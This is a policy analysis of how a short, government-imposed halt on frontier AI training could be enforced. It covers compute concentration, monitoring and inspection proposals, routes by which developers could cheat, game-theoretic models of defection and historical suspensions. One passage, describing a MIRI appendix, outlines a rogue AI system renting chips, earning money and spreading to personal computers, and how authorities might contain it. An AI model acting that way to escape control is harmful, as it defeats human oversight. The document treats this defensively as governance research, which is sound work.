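*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, covers 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%, and companies had rapidly increased their share at the expense of governments and universities. The dataset was incomplete, and the industry has grown quickly since. More recently, William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the ten-year "hardwired pause" proposal, told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. He gave no figures, but if he is roughly right, a few American companies could stop most of the world's frontier training by themselves.

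Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at Stargate, a data centre in Texas. Amazon's Project Rainier has roughly 500,000 chips, each drawing about 500 watts, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Those chips would draw about 250 megawatts in total before any cooling, so nobody could run a cluster that size without the electricity company knowing.

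It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. Rainier both trains Anthropic's Claude models and runs them for customers. If a halt stopped training but let customers keep using existing models, many of the chips would stay on, and an operator could go back to training by changing the software.

Smaller clusters and the models themselves are not concentrated. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, points out that nobody can recall leaked model weights or an open model, and argues that a data centre is easier to hide than a chip factory.

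Small clusters are useful for research too. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), developers worked out around half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers need much more compute to learn whether an idea still works in a large model, so a few weeks of hidden small experiments would not produce a new frontier model. In a short halt, the greater danger is that someone uses a small cluster to run a copied frontier model.

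### How governments would carry out a halt

Most of the detailed designs are for halts of years or decades. Many come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. They are therefore willing to accept very intrusive measures, but they also have good reason to look hard for ways someone could cheat.

Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI list 35 measures and grade how ready the technology for each one is. They see no technical obstacle to inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously, or fitting them with kill switches. They give their lowest grade to tracking chips through security features in the hardware, monitoring chips through software, and controlling personal computers. A government that had to act this month would therefore depend mainly on sending people into data centres.

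One of their plans, "Last-minute Wake-up", assumes that leaders do nothing until AI has caused substantial harm. Governments would first deal with the immediate danger, then start monitoring compute worldwide and strictly limit training.

An appendix covers the emergency itself. Investigators would try to find the hardware a rogue AI system was running on, for instance through its internet address. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites would check that their customers were human, making it harder for the system to rent chips or earn money. Stock markets and power grids would need automatic circuit breakers. If the system had spread to personal computers, the authors suggest research into cutting off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, or using cyberweapons. They don't estimate how long any of this would take, although a halt of inference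 depends on that timing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (total arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility.

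For a short halt, the limit on unmonitored chips would be more useful than the limit on FLOP. At half its rated speed, Rainier would pass 10²⁴ operations in less than two hours, so inspectors visiting weekly could not enforce the FLOP limit there. Sixteen H100s at half speed would need about four years to reach the same total.

Other proposals would be quicker to start. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models for outside customers, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Companies would then have no internal research allowance to stretch. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read messages, code and records of chip use but change nothing. The technology mostly exists, but each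 government would have to let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable companies.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the restriction into the chips, for example by requiring a licence for them to keep working. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that not all the hardware changes are ready. Such chips could make a later halt much faster, but governments would have to install them years before the emergency.

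Developers could also agree among themselves to stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, sets out four versions, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. It warns that an agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law. A government order would avoid that problem. According to TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create an emergency shutdown authority in the United States.

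### Six ways to defect

The table gives separate times for breaking the rules and for getting something useful or dangerous from the breach. The four to six months for a new run is Fithian's figure for GPT-6 Astra, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Defection | Time to first breach | Time to a result | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stopping a training run | None | Days if the run is nearly finished, otherwise months | Hours with inspectors on site, weeks without |
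| Restarting from a checkpoint | Less than an hour to a day | As above | As above |
| Running a copied model at another site | Hours to days | Immediate | Possibly never |
| Stretching an exemption | Days | Weeks | Weeks, if anyone notices |
| Starting a new large run | Days to weeks | Four to six months | Hours with inspectors on site, weeks without |
| Moving or buying thousands of chips | Weeks to months | Months | Weeks to months |

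A developer that ignores the halt and keeps training needs no preparation, and it can tell its staff that the order doesn't cover their project. Restarting after a stop is almost as easy. In 2024 Meta reported 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. It still spent more than 90% of that time training productively, so it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average. Meta had engineers standing by and chips already running. A company that had switched its chips off, or given them to customers, would take longer to restart, perhaps a day.

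Copying a model is also quick. Barnett puts the weights of a leading open model at one terabyte, which takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Setting up the software might take hours or days, but a few chips are then enough to run the model. Moving a training run is much harder because the defector needs another site with tens of thousands of suitable chips.

Exemptions would probably cause the most arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued smaller projects during their own pauses, and a general halt would probably allow some safety testing and, unless it also stopped inference, service to customers. Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate serving customers from training, because for much of the process a model attempts tasks, which uses the chips in the same way as answering a customer's question. During a halt, a developer could collect and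 score millions of attempts, then train a model on them the day after the halt ended. Unless the rules mentioned this practice, the developer might not be breaking them.

Starting a new frontier run would be the slowest way to gain anything from existing chips. If another model took as long to train as Astra, someone who began on the first day of a four-week halt would have finished 15 to 23% of the run when the halt ended. But a developer who had already completed 90% of such a run could finish it in 12 to 18 days. Officials therefore need to know how far along each developer's current run is before they choose a halt's length.

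Buying chips takes longer still. Smugglers of restricted AI chips had months to build up their trade, whereas a four-week halt would probably end before a buyer could collect thousands of chips and find power and cooling for them. Someone could rent a small cluster abroad in minutes, but that would help them run a copied model, not train a frontier one.

### How inspectors could tell training from inference

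Outsiders can quickly detect a model on sale, as Willison did with his script in June. Training is much less visible. OpenAI's restart in October became public after 22 days, which would be most of a four-week halt.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if owners let them in. Most of the other methods it examines need years of research first. One promising device, a secure processor placed beside an existing chip to check its work, might take almost two years to design and test before anyone could start installing it.

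If a halt switched all the chips off, inspectors would only have to check that they stayed off, but if inference continued, they would have to find out what the chips were computing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption alone would reveal training that a government was trying to hide. They prefer limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry text to and from users, but not the huge volumes of data that thousands of chips exchange when training one model. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though engineers would have to make them at every large site.

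Inspectors could also check a data centre's records of its computing. The operator would list every job, the inspectors would rerun a sample, and together they would try to show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. This might work for one company over a few weeks, but rival governments would need a computer they both trusted for the reruns, and they don't have one.

A determined government could also spread training over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together on one large run, so inspectors might have to watch medium-sized sites as well. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a paper on verifying AI agreements, suggests that any enforcement system may fail for training runs below a certain size. Algorithms improve too slowly for that size to change much during a four-week halt.

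People may be more reliable than instruments. Scher cites the inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An AI inspector already working at a site could notice a restart the same day. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower might know about a secret run on the first day, but is unlikely to find a lawyer, contact the authorities and persuade them within two weeks.

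Short-notice inspections could fill part of the gap. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes inspections within 24 hours when there is a credible concern. The treaty banning chemical weapons has long let its members demand such inspections, but Scher notes that none has ever done so. A government may hesitate to accuse another on weak evidence, especially if it expects an accusation in return.

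### How long before a secret programme catches up?

Inspectors might miss some cheating, so a participant has to ask how much it could lose by staying paused while a rival secretly continued. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to calculate this. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to stop improving their AI.

If the follower secretly continues, it can progress through its own research and by picking up ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The leader therefore stays ahead for longer than the time by which it originally led.

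In the simplest version of the model, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / d

months, where d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. Suppose the follower is six months behind. If diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month and contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research at first, T is 12 months, twice the original lead. Gan's full version also lets compute grow and research speed up, with slightly different parameters, but he chose them to give the same 12 months.

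A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much compute catches up in only 4.4 months. It relies entirely on its own research, which does not slow as the gap closes.

The leader keeps its position if

min{D + l, R} < T.

D is the delay before the leader detects the cheating, l is the time it then needs to restart its own programme, and R is the time remaining in the halt. The braces mean that the smaller of the two numbers applies. The leader is exposed for D + l if it detects the cheating, or only until the halt ends and everyone may resume if it never does. Gan calls the time the leader has to act its response window, which is T minus the time it needs to restart.

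If the follower cheats from the first day of a four-week halt (0.92 months) and nobody ever notices, D is infinite, so R is the smaller number. Because 0.92 is less than both 4.4 and 12, the leader is still ahead when the halt ends. In this model, a four-week halt does not need detection to protect the leader's position.

A long pause does require detecting cheating quickly. Gan considers a follower that starts cheating 12 months into a 24-month pause. Because both countries' compute has kept growing during the pause, the follower now needs only 8.6 months to catch up. If the leader takes ten months to notice, it has already lost its lead.

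Gan also asks when governments would agree to a long pause. In his example, each government values mutual restraint at 2.5, cheating successfully at 3.2, and an open race at 1. Getting caught leads to the open race, so if the chance of being caught is 32%, the expected value of cheating is 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. But the leader has to catch cheating within a response window that gets shorter as compute grows, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. After 18.9 months in his main example, monitoring costs more than either government gains from the agreement.

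Gan chose these values to illustrate the argument, and says no evidence guides some of them. The catch-up times also depend on assumptions, several of which come from an AI Futures Project scenario about AI much more advanced than today's. But the result for a four-week halt doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. It would hold even if the true catch-up time were a quarter of his shortest figure, though only by a few days.

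### Equal rivals, renewals and the danger itself

If two developers are equally advanced, neither has a gap to close, so T is zero. A halt of any length then fails the test, because whoever cheats moves ahead at once. Gan responds by asking how large a lead would be decisive. If a country needed six months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive advantage, four weeks of secret work would leave it far short. That reasoning seems sound for two governments, but it may be less reassuring to two companies that expect to launch competing models in the same month.

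If a halt is renewed, someone who has cheated from the first day keeps gaining until it actually ends, whatever end date officials announced. Five terms of four weeks last 140 days, slightly longer than the 4.4 months that a follower with equal compute would need. The flu researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year, so participants in an AI halt would have good reason to doubt an official end date. R should be the longest wait they might realistically face.

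The test also measures who is ahead, which may have little to do with the emergency. As in the hospital example, one hidden copy of a dangerous system can do the damage without putting anyone ahead. If officials fear that any model above a certain level could escape human control, they should worry most about the developer closest to that level. That developer may need only another week of training to reach it, while Gan's follower is still months behind.

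A halt leaves more time to catch anyone who cheats if it begins before models are close to a dangerous capability. *AI breakout time*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that each new AI model helps researchers build the next one faster. On this view, going from 80% to 100% of the way to that capability takes less time than going from 60% to 80%. The percentages are illustrative, and the essay doesn't measure how quickly the effect grows, but it seems right that later steps take less time if AI is speeding up AI research.

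### What a month of solo progress is worth

One common measure of AI ability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, or about 122 days, a developer that works alone for n days increases it by a factor of 2^(n/122). That is a gain of about 8% after 14 days and 17% after 28 days. If the developer's best model could do 16-hour tasks when the halt began, its best model four weeks later could do tasks of almost 19 hours.

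A four-month doubling time is a fairly fast assumption. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives doubling times of seven months for software skills and five months for cyber skills. At a seven-month doubling time, 28 days of work add about 10%.

Developers' existing leads are mostly larger than this. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every four months, a developer with a three-month lead has a model that can do tasks 68% longer than its rival's, and a six-month lead makes them almost three times as long. A developer three months behind could cheat for four weeks and still be two months behind. But some of the leading American companies are probably much closer together, and a company two weeks behind could take the lead by cheating for four weeks.

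The same calculation applies to a government that halts its own industry while its main rival carries on. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A four-week halt would use up about 15% of that time. China could stay out of a short American halt without taking the lead, though it might still build or run whatever the halt was meant to prevent.

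The calculations change if AI progress becomes much faster. The last column of the next table shows how long a developer would need to make up a 68% lead, equal to three months of progress at the four-month rate.

| Doubling time | Gain in 14 days | Gain in 28 days | Days to close a 68% lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 5% | 10% | 160 |
| Four months | 8% | 17% | 91 |
| One month | 38% | 89% | 23 |
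| Two weeks | 100% | 300% | 11 |

With a doubling time of one month, the developer that was three months behind could overtake the leader during a four-week halt. Gan's scenario runs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. By his formulas, the first 28 days cover about 1% of that distance and the last 28 days nearly a quarter, so a four-week breach could be decisive near the end even though it would hardly matter at the beginning.

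These calculations assume that a company that breaks the halt progresses at the industry's normal speed. It would probably be slower in secret, because it might have to use fewer chips and hide the work from most of its own staff. But AI progress is uneven. A company that finished a nearly complete training run during the halt would have a new model on the day the halt ended, and that could be a gain of much more than 17%.

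The new model would also bring in money. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week a company waits, its rivals can release something better and attract its customers, investors and researchers. In a general halt, though, a company that cheated couldn't openly sell its new model until the halt ended, so it would be risking fines, its licence or its executives' freedom for a head start of a few weeks. A rich company might still take that risk if it expected only a fine.

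### Could suspicion end a halt that nobody had broken?

Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped propose the hardwired pause, think large-scale cheating would be very hard to hide. They wrote in Mint that training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. All that time, the cheater would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Their plan would eventually remove that excuse by replacing today's chips with inference-only ones.

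A four-week halt would have to work with today's chips. The argument is strong against a new secret run, because a developer could neither build a hidden site nor finish training in that time. It is weaker against a company that restarts an existing run in its own data centre, where busy chips would look normal. It hardly applies to finishing a run already 90% complete, and does not apply to a copied model on a few chips. Fithian himself told Nautilus that the tools for checking what chips are doing would probably take some time to become reliable.

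Other researchers worry that a halt could collapse even if everyone complied. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that countries with their own hardware might abandon an agreement and join the race if they discovered a rival's secret project and weren't sure they could stop it. Suspicion can spread within hours, and a false accusation might take weeks to disprove. Knowing that training takes months won't reassure a government much if it already believes its rival started months ago.

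Both arguments are plausible, but the second is much stronger for a long halt than for a short one. A government that suspects cheating in a ten-year pause has to fear years of secret progress, while in a fixed four-week halt it has to fear at most four weeks of it, or about 17% at the current assumed rate. If it leaves, it loses whatever protection the halt was giving it and probably starts an open race. It could reasonably demand an inspection and wait instead.

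The exceptions are cases in which a few weeks matter, such as when a government believes that its rival is close to finishing a decisive model, or that AI is progressing so fast that it could not catch up afterwards. A government may also doubt that the halt will end on time. A government that becomes suspicious on day 20 loses little by waiting eight more days, but if it expects officials to extend the halt repeatedly, it has much more reason to restart its own training now.

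## What made suspensions last longer or end sooner

Most developers would gain little by breaking a four-week halt, but some earlier restrictions failed for reasons that had little to do with how much violators stood to gain. The table compares the main cases, with blank cells where evidence is missing.

| Case | Parties | Intended length | Actual length | Time to first breach | Detection lag | Non-participants | What ended it |
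|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesian oil, 1965 | Britain and its supporters | Weeks, Wilson hoped | 14 years | 15 to 45 days | 3 to 4 weeks | South Africa, Portugal | Political settlement |
| AI chip controls, 2022 | US government | No end date | 4 years so far | 8 months at most | | Foreign data centres | Still in force, partly loosened |
| European airspace, 2010 | Over 20 countries | Hours at a time (UK) | 5 days 9½ hours (UK) | None reported | | None under the ash | Higher ash limit |
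| US airspace, 2001 | US government | | 2 days | None reported | | None | Tighter security |
| New York Stock Exchange, 1914 | One exchange | Until further notice | 4½ months | 1 day | 3 days at most | New Street brokers, some bond dealers | Gold exports stopped paying |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 3 countries | 1 year (US offer) | 34 months | 34 months, as far as known | None | France | Soviet tests |
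| H5N1 research, 2012 | 39 researchers | 60 days | 369 days, longer for US-funded work | None reported | | Unknown laboratories | Signatories' decision |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | One company | Until further notice | Almost 19 days | None reported | | Rival developers | New classifier and promises |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | One company | | 2 weeks | None reported | | Rival developers | OpenAI's decision |
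| OpenAI, September 2026 | One company | Until fixed | 4 to 11 days | None reported | | Rival developers | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | One company | | Several weeks | None reported | | Rival developers | |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | One company | At least 6 weeks | Not over | None reported | | Rival developers | |

Twelve cases are too few to show how often a halt of a given kind would hold, and four of them are voluntary pauses by the same two companies within half a year. All twelve are well documented, but a halt that collapsed within an hour might have left almost no record. The goals also differed so much that the lengths are hard to compare. Regulators needed five days to agree on an ash limit, while diplomats failed to agree on a test-ban treaty in 34 months.

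Undetected breaches distort the table most. "None reported" is good evidence that European airliners complied, because controllers could see them on radar, but weak evidence that flu laboratories did, because nobody inspected them. The halts with the least checking can have the fewest reported breaches. The cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims, such as that every halt with non-participants must fail, than for estimating probabilities.

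### Control, cost and substitutes

Control over every point of use did the most to prevent breaches. Air traffic controllers could refuse clearance to any airliner, and Anthropic could disable Fable 5 on every server that hosted it. Britain could watch the port of Beira but could not close the road from South Africa, and fuel soon moved along it. The New York Stock Exchange had no power over the street behind its building, and shares soon traded there. The main evidence against this explanation is the nuclear moratorium and the flu pause, which both lasted at least a year without a known breach even though nobody could physically prevent a test or an experiment.

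But tight control did not make a halt last. The two airspace closures and the Fable 5 order had the tightest control, and the authorities lifted each within three weeks, partly because they were responding to brief emergencies. People who can't get round a rule also have more reason to try to change it.

How hard people push to end a halt depends on what it costs them each day. European airlines were losing about $400 million a day with no promise of help, and regulators changed the rule within a week. Flu researchers kept their salaries and their other projects, and their pause lasted six times as long as planned. Anthropic can probably afford its current delay because its products are still on sale. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a software blog. The post also suggests that Anthropic's share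 price may have jumped when it announced the delay because index funds had to buy the shares that day, as the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

The harm a restriction does to whoever can lift it seems to predict its length better than the total harm does. Harm to the company doesn't explain the Fable 5 case well, because Anthropic lost only two of its models and the government gave way. The suspension also harmed the government, including by weakening its allies' cyber defences. The embargo on Rhodesia did Britain relatively little harm, and it stayed in force for more than 13 years after Rhodesia had found enough oil.

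Substitutes shortened some restrictions and prolonged others. South African petrol gave Rhodesia the fuel the embargo was supposed to deny it. New Street let Americans sell shares but was a poor way for Europeans to get gold out of the country, so it relieved pressure on the exchange without bringing back the main danger. Anthropic's customers also had a substitute. Their open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, but new ones started on Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, according to the Estonian outlet AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Airlines had no substitute to offer passengers stranded across an ocean.

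A planner should therefore have older models ready to replace the suspended one, provided they don't share its fault. In June the older model arguably did share it, since Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws. Having that substitute made the halt easier to bear but also made it look pointless.

### Checking, exit conditions and readiness

Outside checking does not reliably predict how long a halt lasted. The nuclear powers and the flu researchers maintained their halts for a year or more without inspectors, while European airspace, which controllers watched constantly, reopened within a week. Checking can still stop participants from resuming because they suspect others of cheating, and it would be needed most where a few weeks of secret work could be decisive.

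Outsiders can currently check very little. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. But the same post mentions a partial check. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The blogger concludes that Anthropic did move something. Securities law could also help confirm a halt at other listed companies, but OpenAI is not listed.

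The companies that signed September's White House accord on AI safety have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors are supposed to monitor model safety, and they might not notice a restarted training run unless they were also asked to check for one.

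Checks between countries would be harder to arrange. The Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. An inspector can confirm that chips are off without that access, so a complete shutdown of a data centre might be easier for a rival to verify than a partial one.

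Restrictions tended to end sooner when they had clear exit conditions. European regulators had a specific number to debate, and OpenAI had a list of flaws to fix in September. The stock exchange and the flu researchers had no specific test to meet and remained halted for months. The Fable 5 order was an exception because it ended within three weeks without a published test. The AI Central newsletter article *Reauthorized* says that Anthropic replaced Amodei as its lead negotiator with his co-founder Tom Brown, and that several reports credited the change with turning a political confrontation into a technical review. A company should not have to change its negotiator to get a halt lifted, and a published test would make that less necessary.

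Ending a halt sooner is an improvement only if the condition for ending it is a good one. The ash limit rose tenfold in less than a week on thin evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments define in advance what would trigger their emergency powers. Governments could set the conditions for ending a halt at the same time, before anyone knows which company will lose money.

Non-participants defeated the Rhodesian embargo because South Africa could supply what Rhodesia lacked. They did not defeat the nuclear moratorium, because French tests were no substitute for the superpowers' own. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused while Google kept working. A non-participant would be much more dangerous to an AI halt if it had a copy of the faulty model or was only weeks behind the companies that had stopped.

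Readiness to resume did the most harm when one side was much readier than the other. In 1961 the Soviet Union had prepared a full series of nuclear tests, while the United States had not. After the last Soviet test of November 1958, both superpowers could probably have resumed quickly, but neither did. European airlines could have flown on any day of the airspace closure, but they didn't. All the large AI developers would probably be ready to restart, so each could respond to a breach. But a company with a nearly finished model would have an advantage that its rivals couldn't quickly match.

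### Four ways for a restriction to end

A restriction can end because someone violates it, because the authorities lawfully relax it under pressure, because its term expires, or because it has achieved its purpose.

| Ending | Short suspensions | Embargoes |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Nuclear moratorium | Rhodesian oil, in effect, by autumn 1966 |
| Relaxation under pressure | European airspace, Fable 5, partly the flu pause | H20 chips, in part |
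| Expiry | None | None |
| Success | New York Stock Exchange; arguably US airspace and OpenAI's September pause | None clearly |

Only one suspension, the longest, ended because people violated it. No suspension shorter than a year is known to have ended that way. The New York closure was breached from its second day but survived because trading on New Street stayed small.

Two suspensions continued for many months after their deadlines expired. The researchers' 60 days ran out in March 2012, and the American commitment not to test ran out at the end of 1959. OpenAI's two-week pause in August may have ended when a fixed term expired, but the company described its length only afterwards.

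An embargo can fail while still in force. Sanctions on Rhodesia lasted until December 1979, when a settlement ended white minority rule. Britain had wanted this outcome, but it came after a long guerrilla war, so little of it can be credited to the oil embargo.

Past suspensions suggest that officials planning a short AI halt should worry about lifting it too early at least as much as about cheating. Cheating may be a bigger risk in an AI halt than it was in those suspensions, since a company can restart a training run within a day and outsiders may not see it. But officials would face strong pressure to end any halt that stopped services people use, whether or not anyone had cheated.

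### Does a known end date invite cheating?

A fixed term makes a halt easier to accept because it limits what a participant can lose to a cheating rival and forces officials to defend any extension in public. But the term may run out before engineers have fixed the fault. An open-ended halt avoids that problem, but companies have more reason to fight it, and a government could prolong it to pressure a company it dislikes.

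Game theorists have another objection to fixed terms, the last-period argument. Suppose two developers agree to a halt, and each can punish a breach only by restarting its own work. Let *b* be the daily benefit to each of them from mutual restraint instead of an open race, and let *g* be the extra gain from cheating for one day before the other notices and restarts. If the chance that the halt continues for another day is always δ, the halt will last on average δ/(1 − δ) more days. Complying is worthwhile if

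g ≤ b × δ/(1 − δ).

If cheating for a day gains a developer five times the daily benefit of restraint, the developer complies as long as it expects the halt to last at least five more days. That requires δ, the probability that the halt continues from one day to the next, to be at least five-sixths, or about 83%.

If the halt is known to last 28 days, the threat to restart has no force on day 28 because no days remain after it, so both developers cheat. On day 27, each knows that the other will cheat the next day whatever happens, so complying protects nothing and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so both cheat from the start.

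The argument is valid but needs strong assumptions. Each developer has to be sure that the other will reason this way from the last day back to the first. If there is a fair chance that the rival will comply until somebody cheats, perhaps because its managers obey the law or fear the danger, a developer can do better by complying for most of the term. The argument is also weaker if officials may renew the halt, because then there is no certain last day. But an extension gives an undetected cheat more time.

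A short term with renewals still seems better than an open-ended order. Officials should have to publish a new decision for each renewal, explaining which part of the exit test remains unmet, and the law should cap the total length. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei asking for a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" when a government blocks a model or a training run. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block them but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He is probably right, but a deadline would at least make officials explain their judgement regularly.

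### Punishment after the halt

The usual reply to the last-period argument is that a company can still be punished after the halt ends. A regulator can fine it a year later, withdraw its licence or prosecute its executives. The flu researchers also had a known end date, but the NIH would still be deciding on their grants long after it, and no one reported a breach during the first 60 days or later.

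The penalty has to be large if detection is unlikely. Let *G* be the value of cheating to a company that is never caught, *p* the chance that investigators eventually catch it, and *F* the fine. If a company that is caught also loses the whole gain, cheating doesn't pay when

F ≥ G × (1 − p)/p.

If a company would gain $2 billion from a violation but lose that gain if caught, a fine has to be at least $2 billion to deter it when the chance of being caught is 50%, and at least $18 billion when the chance is 10%. If the company could keep the gain even when caught, the fines would have to be at least $4 billion and $20 billion.

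Later punishment fails if nobody can impose it. The Soviet Union faced no court when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, and a government that secretly kept training would not face one now. Later punishment also fails against a company that is close to bankruptcy or expects to become too important to punish. A government that depends on the best available model for its defence may not want to switch it off, even if the developer trained it illegally. Britain tolerated a scheme that kept Rhodesia supplied with oil, even after the oil companies had explained it to ministers. A later fine also can't undo irreversible damage that a forbidden system does during the halt.

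Companies can't easily create these penalties themselves. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article on a Ukrainian news site, says that a slowdown agreed between competitors might count as collusion. It reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. In November the French presidency announced that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a text committing developers to provide ways to interrupt their models. The announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

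A law could remove the gain from training during the halt by requiring a company to delete any model it trained in that period and go back to its last lawful checkpoint. On the first day of the halt, each developer could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of its latest checkpoint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could later ask how the company got from that checkpoint to its next model, and whether it had enough computing time after the halt to do so.

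Such a rule works even if investigators discover the breach months later. But staff will remember what they learned from the forbidden run, and the illegal model may already have helped write the code for its successor. Companies facing the loss of a very expensive model would also work harder to hide a breach.

Amodei's proposed waiting period could deal with part of this. Developers would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A halt law could impose a longer wait on any model finished during the halt or soon after. This would delay the benefit without requiring proof of when every part of the training took place, but it would also penalise a company that had stopped honestly when its model was nearly done.

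The wait would have to be long enough to matter. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. Häggström (2026) calls this inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. It would add up to 12 weeks over the six further generations of Claude that he assumes.

### How much to stop, and whom to exempt or pay

A narrow halt is cheaper, faster to impose and easier to explain, but developers can shift their work to whatever remains legal. In Lifland's model, if a developer delays pretraining by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later in the median case. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei calls the same six weeks very substantial. Both have an interest in the answer, since Lifland wants a much longer pause and Amodei wants credit for this one. They are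 also measuring different things. Anthropic's main aim was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and six weeks of security work may be quite valuable even if research barely slows.

A broad halt is harder to evade, but it also stops safety research and services unrelated to the danger, which would create the kind of pressure that reopened European airspace. The scope should therefore match the emergency. For example, a halt intended to delay the next generation of models has to cover research on existing models as well as pretraining.

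Hospitals and other essential services would need an exemption from any halt that stopped inference. Without one, the halt could kill people, and officials would probably have to abandon it quickly. Emergency flights continued during the ash crisis without undermining the airspace closure, because controllers approved each one. But companies may stretch whatever exemption they get. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work qualifies.

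An exemption for named users is safer than one for a purpose such as safety research. Officials could list hospitals in advance, allow them one older model, and limit the number of chips that serve them. An inspector can check all of that without judging whether an experiment is really about safety. The list would miss some people who need help, so the regulator would have to be able to add names within hours. If the older model had the same dangerous fault as the suspended ones, hospitals would need a way to work without any model.

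Compensation might keep companies from lobbying to end a halt early, but none of the cases is a good test of this. Congress approved aid for American airlines in 2001 after they had resumed flying, and the European Commission proposed relief in 2010 a week after airspace reopened. Compensating companies during an AI halt would be expensive, and the companies would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. It would also seem wrong to pay a developer whose carelessness had caused the emergency.

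A government could limit those problems by paying only rivals and customers who were not at fault, and by covering costs such as rent and electricity but not lost profits. It could also wait until the end of the halt and pay only companies that had passed an inspection, so that they would still have a reason to comply on the last day.
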